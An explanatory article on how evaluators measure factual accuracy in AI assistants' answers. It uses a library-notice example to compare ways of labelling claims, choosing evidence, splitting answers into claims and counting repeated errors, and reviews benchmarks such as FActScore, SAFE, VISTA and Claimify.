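# Measuring factual accuracy in AI assistants' answers: counting correct, distorted and invented claims

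## What a factual-accuracy score counts

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, answers questions in ordinary prose. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to continue a passage one word or part of a word at a time. This basic procedure does not guarantee that a sentence is true, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. Developers, testing firms and academics therefore publish error rates, the percentage of a model's statements or answers that were wrong.

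A factual-accuracy score is the share of statements in a set of answers that are right, or the share that are wrong. Someone has to sort the statements into right and wrong, and this is most of the difficulty, because answers go wrong in very different ways. An answer can garble a fact that is correct in its source, or it can assert something that isn't in the source at all.

### One answer, five claims

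A town library puts out this notice:

> The Harlow Street library reopens on 3 March. It was closed for two years for a £1.2 million refurbishment, most of it paid for by the city council. It will open six days a week.

A user pastes the notice into a chat and wants a short version to send to a friend. The assistant produces this:

> Good news! The library reopens on 3 March after a £2.1 million refurbishment, paid for by the city council. It has a new children's wing and will open six days a week.

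The notice is the *reference*, the evidence against which an evaluator checks the answer. In other cases the reference is the earlier part of a conversation, or what people know about the world. A *claim* is a single statement from the answer that could be true or false, and it is *checkable* if evidence could in principle settle it. "Good news!" is an opinion, so the evaluator excludes it, as they would a greeting or a question, which leaves five checkable claims.

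| Claim in the answer | What the notice has | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The library reopens on 3 March | The same date | Correctly conveyed |
| The refurbishment cost £2.1 million | £1.2 million | Distorted |
| The city council paid for it | The council paid for most of it | Distorted |
| There is a new children's wing | Nothing | Invented |
| The library will open six days a week | The same | Correctly conveyed |

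The reference fully supports a *correctly conveyed* claim. A *distorted* claim changes the meaning of a particular statement in the reference. An *invented* claim has no counterpart in the reference, but the answer states it as fact. Some claims fall between distorted and invented, so an evaluator needs a rule for classifying them. An invented claim may still be true. For example, if a message summarizing a library's notice adds a new children's wing, the library may well have one, but the friend who reads the message will wrongly think the notice mentioned it.

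An *unverifiable* claim is a checkable one that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts. The claim about the children's wing is invented as a report of the notice. If the evaluator also asks whether the wing exists, and neither the library's website nor the council's records settle the question, the claim is unverifiable as a statement about the world.

The answer also leaves out the two-year closure. This is an *omission*, a relevant statement in the reference that the answer does not convey. A count of wrong claims does not include omissions, because it covers only the claims in the answer. For example, a reply consisting only of "The library reopens on 3 March" would contain no errors, even though it also omits the two-year closure.

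If distorted and invented claims both count as wrong, three of the five claims are wrong. The *claim-level rate*, wrong claims divided by claims checked, is 60%.

### Agreement with the source and agreement with the world

Suppose the clerk who typed the notice transposed two digits and the refurbishment really cost £2.1 million. The assistant's figure would then be true, although it misreports the notice, and a careful answer repeating the notice's £1.2 million would be false. Researchers call agreement with the supplied source *faithfulness* and agreement with the world *factuality*. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) adopted this usage partly because others had not kept to it. Some earlier work on summaries treated the source document as the "fact", which makes the two words interchangeable.

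The same answer can be marked correct or wrong depending on the source it is checked against. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asked where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might mark this as an error because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might accept it because it is true. Liu and colleagues want evaluators to state which sources they will check against, and which one prevails when two disagree, before they mark each claim true, false or unknown.

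### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

Many papers sort errors using two older terms, *intrinsic* and *extrinsic*. Roughly, an intrinsic error contradicts the source, and an extrinsic error is a claim that cannot be found in it. The exact definitions have changed at least twice.

The distinction between distorted and invented claims comes from research on automatic summaries. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, collected five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four by neural systems and one by the BBC's own journalists. Three annotators checked every summary against its article. The researchers defined an intrinsic hallucination as one that misuses material from the article. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for mayor of London and named Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. A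 system's summary called Khan a "former London mayor", combining a name and an office that both appear in the article. An extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside the article, and it can be true. Another summary correctly dated the election to 2016, although the year appeared nowhere in the article.

The best of the four systems produced faithful summaries 26.9% of the time. When Maynez and colleagues also accepted unfaithful summaries that were factually correct, the share of the same summaries that passed rose to 34.7%. Of the sentences that journalists had written to introduce the articles, 76.9% contained something the remaining text did not support, slightly more than for the best system's summaries. The journalists often gave facts in the introduction that the rest of the article did not repeat, which few people would call inaccurate reporting.

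Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021) applied the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic errors to dialogue in *Neural Path Hunter*. Their reference was a knowledge graph, which stores facts in the form "The BFG, written by, Roald Dahl". Annotators judged 1,500 replies from a version of GPT-2, an early language model, that the researchers had trained further on conversations tied to such facts. An extrinsic error introduced something with no matching fact in the relevant part of the graph, and an intrinsic error linked two things from the graph in a way the graph did not support. One reply credited Dahl with *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*, both by H. G. Wells. Across five methods of picking the model's next word, 18% to 28% of replies had only extrinsic errors, and 2% to 7% had only intrinsic ones.

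Ji and colleagues then defined the two terms in wording that many later papers use. In their survey, intrinsic output contradicts the source, and extrinsic output is anything the source neither supports nor contradicts. For dialogue, the source is the conversation so far, any knowledge supplied with it, or both. If a booking system's record lists the Pickwick Hotel as moderately priced but doesn't give its city, a reply that calls it expensive is intrinsic, and a reply that places it in San Diego is extrinsic.

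This makes "intrinsic" slightly narrower than it was in 2020. A claim that misuses a source usually contradicts it too, but one claim in the library answer may be an exception. "Paid for by the city council" reworks the notice's phrase "most of it paid for by the city council", but arguably doesn't contradict it, since whoever pays for all of something also pays for most of it. The label "distorted" keeps the older sense, so it applies either way, because the claim has an identifiable origin in the notice but has a different meaning. "Invented" corresponds fairly closely to "extrinsic".

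An extrinsic claim can be true under either wording. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, illustrate this with a passage in which a man called Deckard can buy a Nubian goat for his wife, Iran. The sentence "Deckard can purchase a goat in Iran" is an intrinsic error, while "A Nubian goat is a British domestic goat breed" is extrinsic and correct. CH-Wang and colleagues call both hallucinations, because they use the word for anything not grounded in the source, whether true or false.

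The second shift came with assistants that often answer without a document. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) redefined an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's *training data*, and an intrinsic one as output inconsistent with the input. Its intrinsic category includes content that the input neither supports nor contradicts, so the children's wing, which was extrinsic under the 2022 wording, could now count as intrinsic.

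Bang and colleagues also treat factuality as separate from hallucination. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 might, in late 2024, name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer is out of date, but by their definition it is not a hallucination, because the training data supports it. Conversely, if a document places the 2024 Games on Mars and the user asks where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is a hallucination even though it is true. The definition is coherent but hard to apply, because outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues build their questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it.

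### What "hallucination" covers

Most published error rates for assistants are called "hallucination rates", and "hallucination" is the least settled of these terms. Ji and colleagues recount that computer vision researchers first used it as a positive term for techniques such as adding plausible detail to a low-resolution image. In machine translation, it came to mean a fault in which the translation has no connection to the original sentence. Researchers studying summaries extended it to any passage that the summarized document does not support. Many authors now use it for any fluent but false statement about the world.

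In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose restricting "hallucination" to errors that a model makes without any sign of doubt. If the assistant had written "I'm not sure, but there may be a children's wing", they would record expressed uncertainty, whether or not the wing exists. They audited 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, of whom 23 agreed that hallucination and uncertainty should be kept separate and four said their own work had done so.

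The share of claims in the library answer that count as hallucinated ranges from 20% to 60%, depending on the definition. Maynez and colleagues would count all three faulty claims, or 60%. Liu and colleagues count only claims that the reference makes false. They would count the cost and the funding, or 40%, but label the wing unknown because the notice leaves open whether there is one. (An evaluator who stipulated that the notice was a complete account of the library could still get 60%.) Someone who takes "hallucinating" in the everyday sense of making things up would count only the wing, or 20%, which is the one faulty claim that Liu and colleagues leave out.

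Real figures are no easier to compare. In autumn 2026, two leading models each had a published hallucination rate of about 4%. One was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 4% on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall. This rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. The rest of those questions received a partial answer or an *abstention*, meaning that the model declined to answer or admitted that it did not know.

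The other comes from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, which lists 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark" against 12.2% for its predecessor. The announcement also describes a test of misleading claims that the model makes about *its own capabilities*, but it is unclear whether this is the same benchmark. If it is, we can infer very little from the 4.2% about how the model would handle a library notice. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that the published figure fell to 2% within hours and then went back to 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers told her that the model's technical documentation gave "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items.

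Other rates differ in the unit they count. The software company Vectara ranks models by their summaries of a fixed set of articles, and counts a summary as hallucinated if the company's detection program scores it below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of 950 multi-turn conversations, counts claims. A claim fails if either its reference or its content is ungrounded, so a sound statement with a bad citation counts against the model. Claude Opus 4.5, a strong model of the time, hallucinated in more than 30% of cases on this benchmark even with web search. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* uses two units on an axis labelled "Hallucination Rate". For the model o3, it shows that 12.7% of claims were incorrect and 22.0% of responses had at least one major incorrect claim.

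### From an answer to a rate

An evaluator turns answers into a published rate in five stages, each of which can change the rate even if the answers stay the same.

1. Fix the reference. If the evaluator admits the architect's plans as evidence alongside the notice, and the plans show a children's wing, the invented claim becomes a correct one and the library rate falls from 60% to 40%.
2. Split the answer into claims, a step known as *segmentation*. Treating "a £2.1 million refurbishment, paid for by the city council" as one claim leaves four claims, two of them wrong, for a rate of 50%.
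3. Label each claim, either by hand or with a *judge*, a model that does the labelling in place of a person. A lenient reader who lets the funding claim pass as near enough finds two errors in five.
4. Divide by a total. Dividing by claims gives 60%, whereas the *answer-level rate*, the share of answers with at least one wrong claim, is 100%, because the only answer here contains an error.
5. Correct the rate and report it. If a judge is known to miss some errors, the raw count is too low and the evaluator can adjust it. The report also has to give the number of claims behind the rate, since five claims from one answer say almost nothing about how the assistant performs in general.

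## Deciding what each claim is checked against

An evaluator can check a claim against a document the user supplied, the earlier conversation, or the world. In the library answer, the label for the claim about a new children's wing depends on which of these the evaluator picks and what they find there.

| Evidence the evaluator admits | What it has on the wing | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The notice alone | Nothing | Invented |
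| The notice and the earlier conversation | A remark by the user about the new wing | Correctly conveyed |
| The architect's plans, if they show a wing | A children's wing | Correctly conveyed |
| The architect's plans, if they show none | A building without one | Invented, and false |
| The library's website | Opening hours, but no list of rooms | Unverifiable |

Each of these labels is defensible, and the user's request usually decides between them. A user who asks for a short version of a notice wants only what the notice contains, but one who asks what is new at the library wants the truth, and the notice is only part of the evidence for that. The second row is the hardest to judge. If the user had already mentioned the wing, the assistant did not make it up, but the friend would still think the library had announced it.

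In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) count a statement as attributable to a source if an ordinary listener would accept it with "According to" and the source's name in front. "According to the notice, there is a new children's wing" fails this test, regardless of what the user said earlier or what was actually built. The researchers deliberately leave open whether the source is right. They call their framework Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), and later researchers also use that name for the dialogue replies they labelled with it.

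### When the evidence runs out

An evaluator checks claims against a chosen source that stands in for the facts, such as Wikipedia or a list of trusted websites, and every such source has gaps.

Saeed and Razniewski (2026) show in *LLMpedia* how much the gaps matter. They had GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, without search. The first article was about the American engineer Vannevar Bush. Links in each article supplied the subjects of later ones, so the number of links between an article and the one on Bush is a rough measure of how obscure its subject is. A second model extracted up to ten claims from each article in a sample and compared them with Wikipedia's article on the same subject. It labelled each claim supported, refuted or lacking sufficient evidence.

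| Links from the first article | Articles checked | True | False | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 184 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 134 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 6 | 102 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The share of claims found true fell from 94% for common subjects to 56% for obscure ones, while the share found false never exceeded 2%. The top row covers only ten articles, but the fall is steep even without it. Counting every unsupported claim as wrong would make the error rate rise from 6% to 44%, while counting only refuted claims would make it fall from 2% to 1%.

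Saeed and Razniewski favour the second reading. They conclude that the model does not assert more falsehoods about obscure subjects, and that the evidence doesn't cover the correct claims it makes about them. The counts don't establish this, because a claim that Wikipedia can't settle may be a little-known fact or an invention, and they accept in their companion paper, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), that the evidence can't distinguish the two. Six links out, the real error rate could be anywhere from 1% to 44%, if the judge's labels are right. A rate close to 1% would be surprising, since models are usually trained on much less text about obscure subjects. The table also leaves out 98 of the 200 subjects sampled at that distance, because Wikipedia had no usable article on them.

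The judge also makes mistakes. A person reviewed 99 of its verdicts on Wikipedia evidence, 33 for each label, and found only 24 refuted claims among all 99, so the judge had wrongly marked at least nine claims as refuted.

Changing the reference source also changes the result. Saeed and Razniewski had the model write about the subjects of 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles. They found 86.0% of the claims true when checked against Wikipedia, and 76.3% when checked against pages from a list of 133 approved websites. The share found false hardly changed (0.8% and 0.7%), so nearly all of the difference came from claims that could not be confirmed or refuted using the websites. LLMpedia's lead over Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, also shrank from 6.9 percentage points with Wikipedia as the reference to 2.9 with the websites.

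For a single article, the change can be in the opposite direction. When GPT-5-mini wrote about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of the ten claims that the judge extracted and refuted none. The companion paper reports that the approved websites supported five of the other six.

The range of possible error rates is just as wide for claims from conversations. In *FineDialFact*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 claims from dialogue replies, some written by people and some by models. Annotators read the earlier conversation and checked each claim against passages from Wikipedia. They found 381 supported and 97 refuted, and marked the other 522 "not enough information". The share of wrong claims was therefore between 9.7%, if all 522 were correct, and 61.9%, if all were wrong.

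Some of the 522 may not be factual claims at all, because FineDialFact has no separate label for opinions. "I love that film" and an obscure date that Wikipedia omits would both get "not enough information", but more evidence could settle only the date. *DialFact* (2021), an earlier dataset that also uses Wikipedia, avoids this by setting aside replies that contain only opinions or personal information before checking the rest.

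### Earlier turns as context and as evidence

Suppose the user goes on to ask how long the library was closed and what the money paid for. The assistant replies:

> It was closed for two years. The £2.1 million went mostly on the children's wing.

Without the first turn, nobody could tell what "it" or the £2.1 million refers to. An evaluator therefore needs the earlier conversation to work out what the reply claims, even if the notice is the only evidence for checking those claims.

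Rashkin and colleagues have annotators use the conversation to work out what an answer means before checking it against a source document. In their main example, a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album, learns that it was *Wonderwall Music*, and asks how old he was when it came out. The system answers that he was 25. An annotator expands this into "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released", and then checks whether the source document supports the expanded sentence. Annotators don't see the document until they have expanded the answer, because otherwise they might use it to guess what a vague reply meant.

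Using earlier turns as *evidence* is riskier. The £2.1 million figure came from the assistant's first answer, so that answer supports it. If the evaluator accepts everything in the conversation as evidence, an assistant can make an error once and then cite its own earlier answer to support it.

A user's statements are good evidence for the user's name or plans, but much weaker evidence for what a building contains. If a user wrongly believes that a building has a children's wing and asks when it opens, an assistant that accepts this is consistent with the conversation but still wrong. *DiaHalu* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a set of 1,103 dialogues that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced by talking to copies of themselves. It labels this kind of misplaced trust "overreliance" and lists it separately from replies that conflict with the conversation.

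Two other dialogue datasets avoid the problem by accepting only the supplied document as evidence. One is the BEGIN benchmark, described in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021). Annotators sorted about 12,000 replies from older dialogue systems, labelling 23.5% fully attributable to the supplied text, 70.1% not fully attributable, and 6.4% "generic", such as "I don't know about that". A reply with any unsupported part counts as not fully attributable, even if everything in it is true. In a pilot, the researchers tried to separate unsupported replies from contradictory and off-topic ones, but found the boundaries too hard to define. The 70.1% therefore can't be read as a rate of falsehood.

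The other is *FaithDial* (2022), by Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues. It builds on Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations in which one person, the "wizard", uses Wikipedia to tell another about a topic. *FaithDial* counts a wizard's reply as faithful only if it follows logically from the Wikipedia text supplied for that turn, not from the earlier conversation. One wizard, asked "Do you surf?", replied that they loved it. The supplied sentence only explained what surfing is, so the reply counted as partly hallucinated, although a person wrote it and may well have been telling the truth.

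Workers rewrote such replies as if a bot were speaking, so this wizard now says it is a virtual bot and can't surf. Read literally, the definition also rules out the new reply, because a sentence about surfing implies nothing about bots. The researchers evidently wanted to allow such admissions, and they instructed the wizard to acknowledge what it doesn't know.

They judged only 20.9% of the original wizards' replies faithful, compared with 94.4% in a sample of 500 after editing. Rashkin and colleagues had found 15.6% faithful in their own sample from the same collection. The wizards were chatting about their hobbies, and most were presumably not lying. As with the BBC journalists' introductions, the scores are low largely because the reference covers only a small part of what people naturally talk about.

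### VISTA, step by step

*VISTA* (Verification In Sequential Turn-based Assessment; Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) uses some of the earlier conversation as evidence but tries to exclude the assistant's own mistakes. It gives each task to a language model with written instructions and worked examples. The procedure should run as follows on the second library turn.

1. **Set up a memory.** The evaluator can begin with a list of facts about the assistant's situation, for example that it is a guide in a particular museum. Lewis and colleagues left the list empty in their experiments.
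2. **Extract the claims.** The model reads the assistant's latest turn together with the earlier ones and lists each claim as a sentence that makes sense on its own. "It was closed for two years" becomes "The library was closed for two years". The instructions also ask for anything the turn takes for granted, so "There is a children's wing" should appear as a claim too.
3. **Verify them.** The model compares each claim with the memory and with the reference text, here the notice. It marks a claim as verified only if one of them directly supports it. The two-year closure passes, and everything else in the turn fails.
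4. **Sort the failures.** The £2.1 million is *contradicted*. The wing, and the claim that most of the money went on it, are *lacking evidence*. There are two other labels, *out of scope* for opinions and personal experiences, and *abstention* for statements like "I don't know".
5. **Update the memory.** The program adds verified and out-of-scope claims before it moves to the next turn. The closure goes in. The £2.1 million and the wing stay out, so the assistant can't use them later as evidence. After the last turn, the program adds up the labels for the whole conversation.

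Lewis and colleagues call every claim that fails the third step "unverifiable", including contradicted claims. The term usually covers only claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts.

Three linguistics students also labeled claims by hand in 227 assistant turns from 140 conversations. The conversations came from AIS, BEGIN, FaithDial and another dialogue dataset, FADE. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's published counts, because the percentages it prints do not quite match them.

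| Label | Claims | Share of 888 |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 418 | 47.1% |
| Out of scope (subjective) | 227 | 25.6% |
| Lacking evidence | 213 | 24.0% |
| Abstention | 22 | 2.5% |
| Contradicted | 8 | 0.9% |

If every claim without support counts as an error, as in many older dialogue datasets, the error rate is 52.9%. Excluding opinions and abstentions leaves 639 claims, of which 221 (34.6%) lack evidence or contradict it. Only eight of the 639 (1.3%) are contradictions. Even that rate overstates how common contradictions are in these datasets, because Lewis and colleagues deliberately added 20 conversations in which a model had flagged a contradiction.

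The students disagreed with the datasets' original labels on 60 of the 227 turns (26.4%). In 52 of these, the students found something unsupported in a turn originally labelled as supported. The problem was a factual claim that lacked evidence or contradicted the evidence in 34 turns, and an opinion or an expression of uncertainty in the other 18. Lewis and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to errors in the original labels, but they concede that the students may have been stricter because they saw each reply broken into separate claims.

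The students could verify only six of the 60 turns once they took the earlier conversation into account. In one, the assistant wrote that "the EDM-pop duo" broke through with a song in 2014. The previous turn made clear that the duo was the Chainsmokers, and the evidence for the rest again came from the supplied document.

### What the conversation adds

Lewis and colleagues tested which parts of VISTA mattered by removing them one at a time. They used DeepSeek-V3 and 2,229 turns from FaithDial, and measured how often VISTA agreed with the dataset's labels on whether a turn contained anything unsupported.

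| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full VISTA | 81.70% |
| Without the memory during verification | 81.74% |
| Without any earlier conversation | 77.24% |
| Without worked examples in the instructions | 70.17% |

Removing the memory made no difference. Removing the earlier conversation altogether lowered the score by about 4.5 points, and removing the worked examples lowered it by 11.5. FaithDial is a poor test of whether evidence from earlier turns is useful, because its definition of faithfulness excludes the earlier conversation. A memory that correctly verified a claim from a previous turn could even lower the score. Lewis and colleagues make a similar point about the existing datasets in general. The test does support giving the model the earlier turns to interpret a reply.

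FActScore, an earlier method that checks claims one by one without using the conversation, was 63.75% accurate with the same model and dataset. VISTA's advantage varied widely between datasets. On the AIS replies, VISTA was 59.6% accurate and FActScore was 58.8% accurate.

VISTA does badly at catching an assistant's self-contradictions, where its memory ought to be most useful. Lewis and colleagues tested it on 500 dialogues without reference documents, half of which contained a reply that contradicted an earlier turn. With DeepSeek-V3, VISTA caught 21.2% of the contradictions, while the same model caught 52.0% when it just read the conversation and answered whether there was one. For GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, the figures were 15.2% and 86.8%. GPT-4o did about equally well both ways, at 62.4% and 63.6%.

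Part of the trouble comes from isolating the claims. Lewis and colleagues give the example of two extracted claims about "the assistant's brother", one placing him outside town and the other in the city. On their own, these don't strictly conflict, because the assistant might have two brothers. The whole conversation makes it clear that both claims are about the same brother, but VISTA's verification step uses the extracted claims and the memory without the full conversation, so the model lacks this information when it looks for a contradiction. Lewis and colleagues also suspect that reasoning models overthink such narrow tasks.

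They suggest an optional step in which a strong model reads the conversation and checks whether the latest turn contradicts an earlier one. This should catch the contradiction about the brother, but it could also flag a correction as an error. If the assistant corrected its figure in the library conversation to £1.2 million, the new figure would contradict its first answer. An evaluator should record that as a correction, which requires checking the notice as well. Consistency with earlier turns is worth measuring, but it needs a separate score because an assistant can repeat the same false claim throughout a conversation.

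### Counting an error that comes back

The second library turn adds three claims to the five from the first.

| Claim in the second turn | What the notice has | Label | New? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library was closed for two years | The same | Correctly conveyed | Yes |
| The refurbishment cost £2.1 million | £1.2 million | Distorted | No, a repeat |
| Most of the money went on the children's wing | Nothing | Invented | Yes |

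The claim about the cost is a *repeated* error, the same wrong claim made again. The claim about how the library spent the money is an *inherited* error, a new wrong claim that builds on an old one. The assistant could hardly have made this claim without first inventing the wing.

The error rate is 62.5% (five of eight claims) if the evaluator counts every occurrence, and 57.1% (four of seven) if each distinct claim counts once. The inherited error counts under both rules because it gives the user new, unsupported information.

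Counting repeats reflects what the user reads. The user is more likely to remember a figure that appears three times, and may copy any one of those turns into an email without the others. The assistant also had the notice available in the second turn and could have corrected itself. VISTA in effect counts repeats, since it checks the claims in every turn afresh and doesn't remove duplicates.

The drawback of counting repeats is that correct claims repeat too. Suppose the assistant had followed its first answer with ten reminders that the library reopens on 3 March. With repeats included, three errors in fifteen claims make 20%, although the user has learned nothing new and all three errors remain. Counting distinct claims keeps the rate at 60%, and is also less sensitive to how the evaluator extracts claims. If "There is a children's wing" counts as a separate claim in the second turn, as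 it would under VISTA's instructions, the rate with repeats rises to six in nine, or 66.7%. The rate for distinct claims stays at four in seven, because the wing was already on the list.

It is harder to establish how often errors lead to further errors. Chen and colleagues looked for this pattern in the DiaHalu dialogues that contained at least one error. For each round after the first, they recorded whether it contained an error and whether any earlier round did. Rounds with both were the most common of the three combinations they counted, and their share grew as the dialogues went on. They took this as confirmation that hallucinations "snowball".

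Some of that growth is arithmetic, because once a dialogue has had an error, every later round has an error before it. A hard topic could also produce mistakes in round after round without any of them causing the next. Separating these explanations would require rerunning the same conversations with the first error corrected. The evidence for plain repetition is more direct, since *HalluHard* reports that wrong references from early turns reappear in later ones.

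Counting distinct claims is the better default for comparing assistants, because some restate themselves far more than others. The evaluator should report repeats separately, as in "four wrong claims out of seven, one of them repeated once", since a user who sees the wrong price twice is worse off than one who sees it once. The evaluator also needs a rule for deciding when two claims are the same. "£2.1 million" and "just over two million pounds" are probably the same claim, while "£2.1 million" and "£2.2 million" are two different errors, even though both distort the same line of the notice.

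## Splitting an answer into claims

With the evidence fixed, the evaluator turns the answer into a list of claims. The person or model that labels the claims often sees them without the original answer. If the evaluator misquotes the assistant in the list, the misquotation counts toward the score as if the assistant had written it.

### The procedure by hand

Suppose the user in the library conversation now asks whether it's worth taking the children. The assistant replies:

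> Definitely! According to the notice, it reopens on 3 March and will open six days a week. The new children's wing may have a café. You could go as soon as the doors open on 3 March.

An evaluator could work through the reply like this.

1. Drop text that asserts nothing. "Definitely!" is an opinion and "You could go" is advice. The last sentence also gives a date, which stays.
2. Split compound statements. The date and the opening days become two claims, because one could be right and the other wrong.
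3. Replace pronouns. "It" becomes "the Harlow Street library", the name in the notice.
4. Keep hedges and attributions. "May have a café" must not become "has a café". "According to the notice" also stays. If the notice has the wrong date, the claim is true with those words and false without them.
5. Surface presuppositions, the things a sentence takes for granted. "The new children's wing may have a café" presupposes that there is a new children's wing.
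6. Remove duplicates. The reply gives the reopening date twice. The second version lacks "according to the notice", but an evaluator who checks only against the notice would label both the same way and needs only one. Claims that repeat an earlier turn stay on the list, marked as repeats.
7. Check each claim against the original wording, to make sure that the assistant's words commit it to the claim.

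This leaves four claims.

| Claim | Words it comes from |
|---|---|
| According to the notice, the Harlow Street library reopens on 3 March | "According to the notice, it reopens on 3 March" |
| According to the notice, the Harlow Street library will open six days a week | "and will open six days a week" |
| The Harlow Street library has a new children's wing | "The new children's wing" |
| The new children's wing at the Harlow Street library may have a café | "may have a café" |

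A program can do part of the last step. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a system for summarizing several documents, in which a model must copy a quotation from the source to support each claim it extracts. Ordinary software then searches the source for the quotation and discards the claim if it finds no close match. An evaluator could do the same with an assistant's answer as the source. A match shows only that the quoted words appear in the answer, so the evaluator would still need to check whether they support the claim. Discarding unmatched claims will also lose a few good ones.

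### FActScore and SAFE

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of splitting an answer into *atomic facts*, short sentences that each convey one piece of information. Whole sentences were too large a unit because ChatGPT's contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A labeller has to mark all of a mixed sentence unsupported or call it "partly supported", a label that people apply inconsistently.

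Min and colleagues chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, asked three systems for a biography of each, and excluded replies in which the system declined to answer. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split each biography into atomic facts, and annotators revised the list. Other annotators marked each fact as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the request. The work cost about $4 per biography. A biography's score is the share of its facts marked as supported, and a system's FActScore is the average over the biographies it wrote. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity, which searches the web before answering, scored 71.5%.

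The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues picked biographies because they come reasonably close to meeting these conditions.

Their figures also show how much the first step of the procedure matters. Annotators were told to mark a fact irrelevant if it should be removed from the biography without being checked, but the published scores can be reproduced only by counting irrelevant facts in the total, which lowers the scores. Leaving them out would raise ChatGPT's score to roughly 65% and Perplexity's to about 85%. Perplexity's biographies contained irrelevant facts because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Some opinions were also counted as facts, including five of the 30 unsupported facts that the researchers sampled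 from Perplexity's biographies. One of the five was a journalist's praise for the actor Chadwick Boseman.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, checks claims against Google results instead of a fixed source. Metropolitansky and Larson describe and rerun its steps in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025). A model first splits each sentence into claims without seeing the rest of the answer, using FActScore's instructions with some additions. It then reads the whole answer and rewrites each claim to stand alone. To check a claim, a model writes five search queries one at a time, using the results of each to improve the next. A model then decides whether the top three results from each query, taken together, support the claim. The search starts from the claim alone, so a vague claim can bring back evidence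 about something else.

SAFE has no instructions for handling sentences without a factual claim. In 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, SAFE extracted at least one claim from 98.7% of sentences, although human annotators found factual claims in only 63%.

### Sentences with more than one reading

Metropolitansky and Larson built their own claim extractor, Claimify. It takes one sentence at a time, together with the user's question and some of the surrounding sentences, and can return no claim.

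A model first decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable and cuts the rest. It cuts "mind blowing speeds" from a sentence about a spinning neutron star and keeps the figure of up to 600 rotations per second. Claimify also discards pure speculation, such as a prediction that a treatment "could revolutionize" transplants, and would presumably discard the café example for the same reason. This is fair to an assistant that was only guessing, but an evaluator who wants to know how often it guesses has to count those sentences separately.

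The model then checks for ambiguity. In "They will update the policy next year", it may be unclear who "they" are, which policy is meant, or which year. Grammar can also be ambiguous. Saying that AI "has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that it advanced both fields at both companies or one field at each. The model decides whether readers who saw the question and the context would agree on one reading. If they would, it rewrites the sentence to make that reading explicit. If not, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts.

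One sentence that Claimify dropped cited CNN on the merits of solar power, then added that solar could dominate the US grid within ten years. Readers can't tell whether CNN or the assistant made that prediction, and anyone who guesses might attribute it to the wrong one. But when ambiguous sentences are dropped, any false claims in them aren't counted. Claimify dropped between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences as ambiguous across the three models Metropolitansky and Larson tried.

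Finally, the model splits what remains into claims and puts any context it infers in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets show the labeller that these words are less certain than the rest.

### Small claims and enough context

Splitting an answer into small claims removes their context, and restoring that context makes the claims larger again. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) illustrates this with a model's biography of Quentin Tarantino, which calls him "one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema". He is an influential director, but the decade is wrong because he was born in 1963.

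| Method | Claims from the sentence | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Split only | He was a director; he worked in 1930s cinema; he was highly influential | 2 of 3 |
| Split, then add context | The same three with his name, each mentioning the 1930s | 0 of 3 |
| Add context, then split | The first three with his name, plus one that he is an American filmmaker | 3 of 4 |

In the second row, one false detail makes all three claims count as false. In the third, the background fact about his nationality is counted with the sentence's claims. It may be counted again with the next sentence and inflate the score unless someone removes the duplicates.

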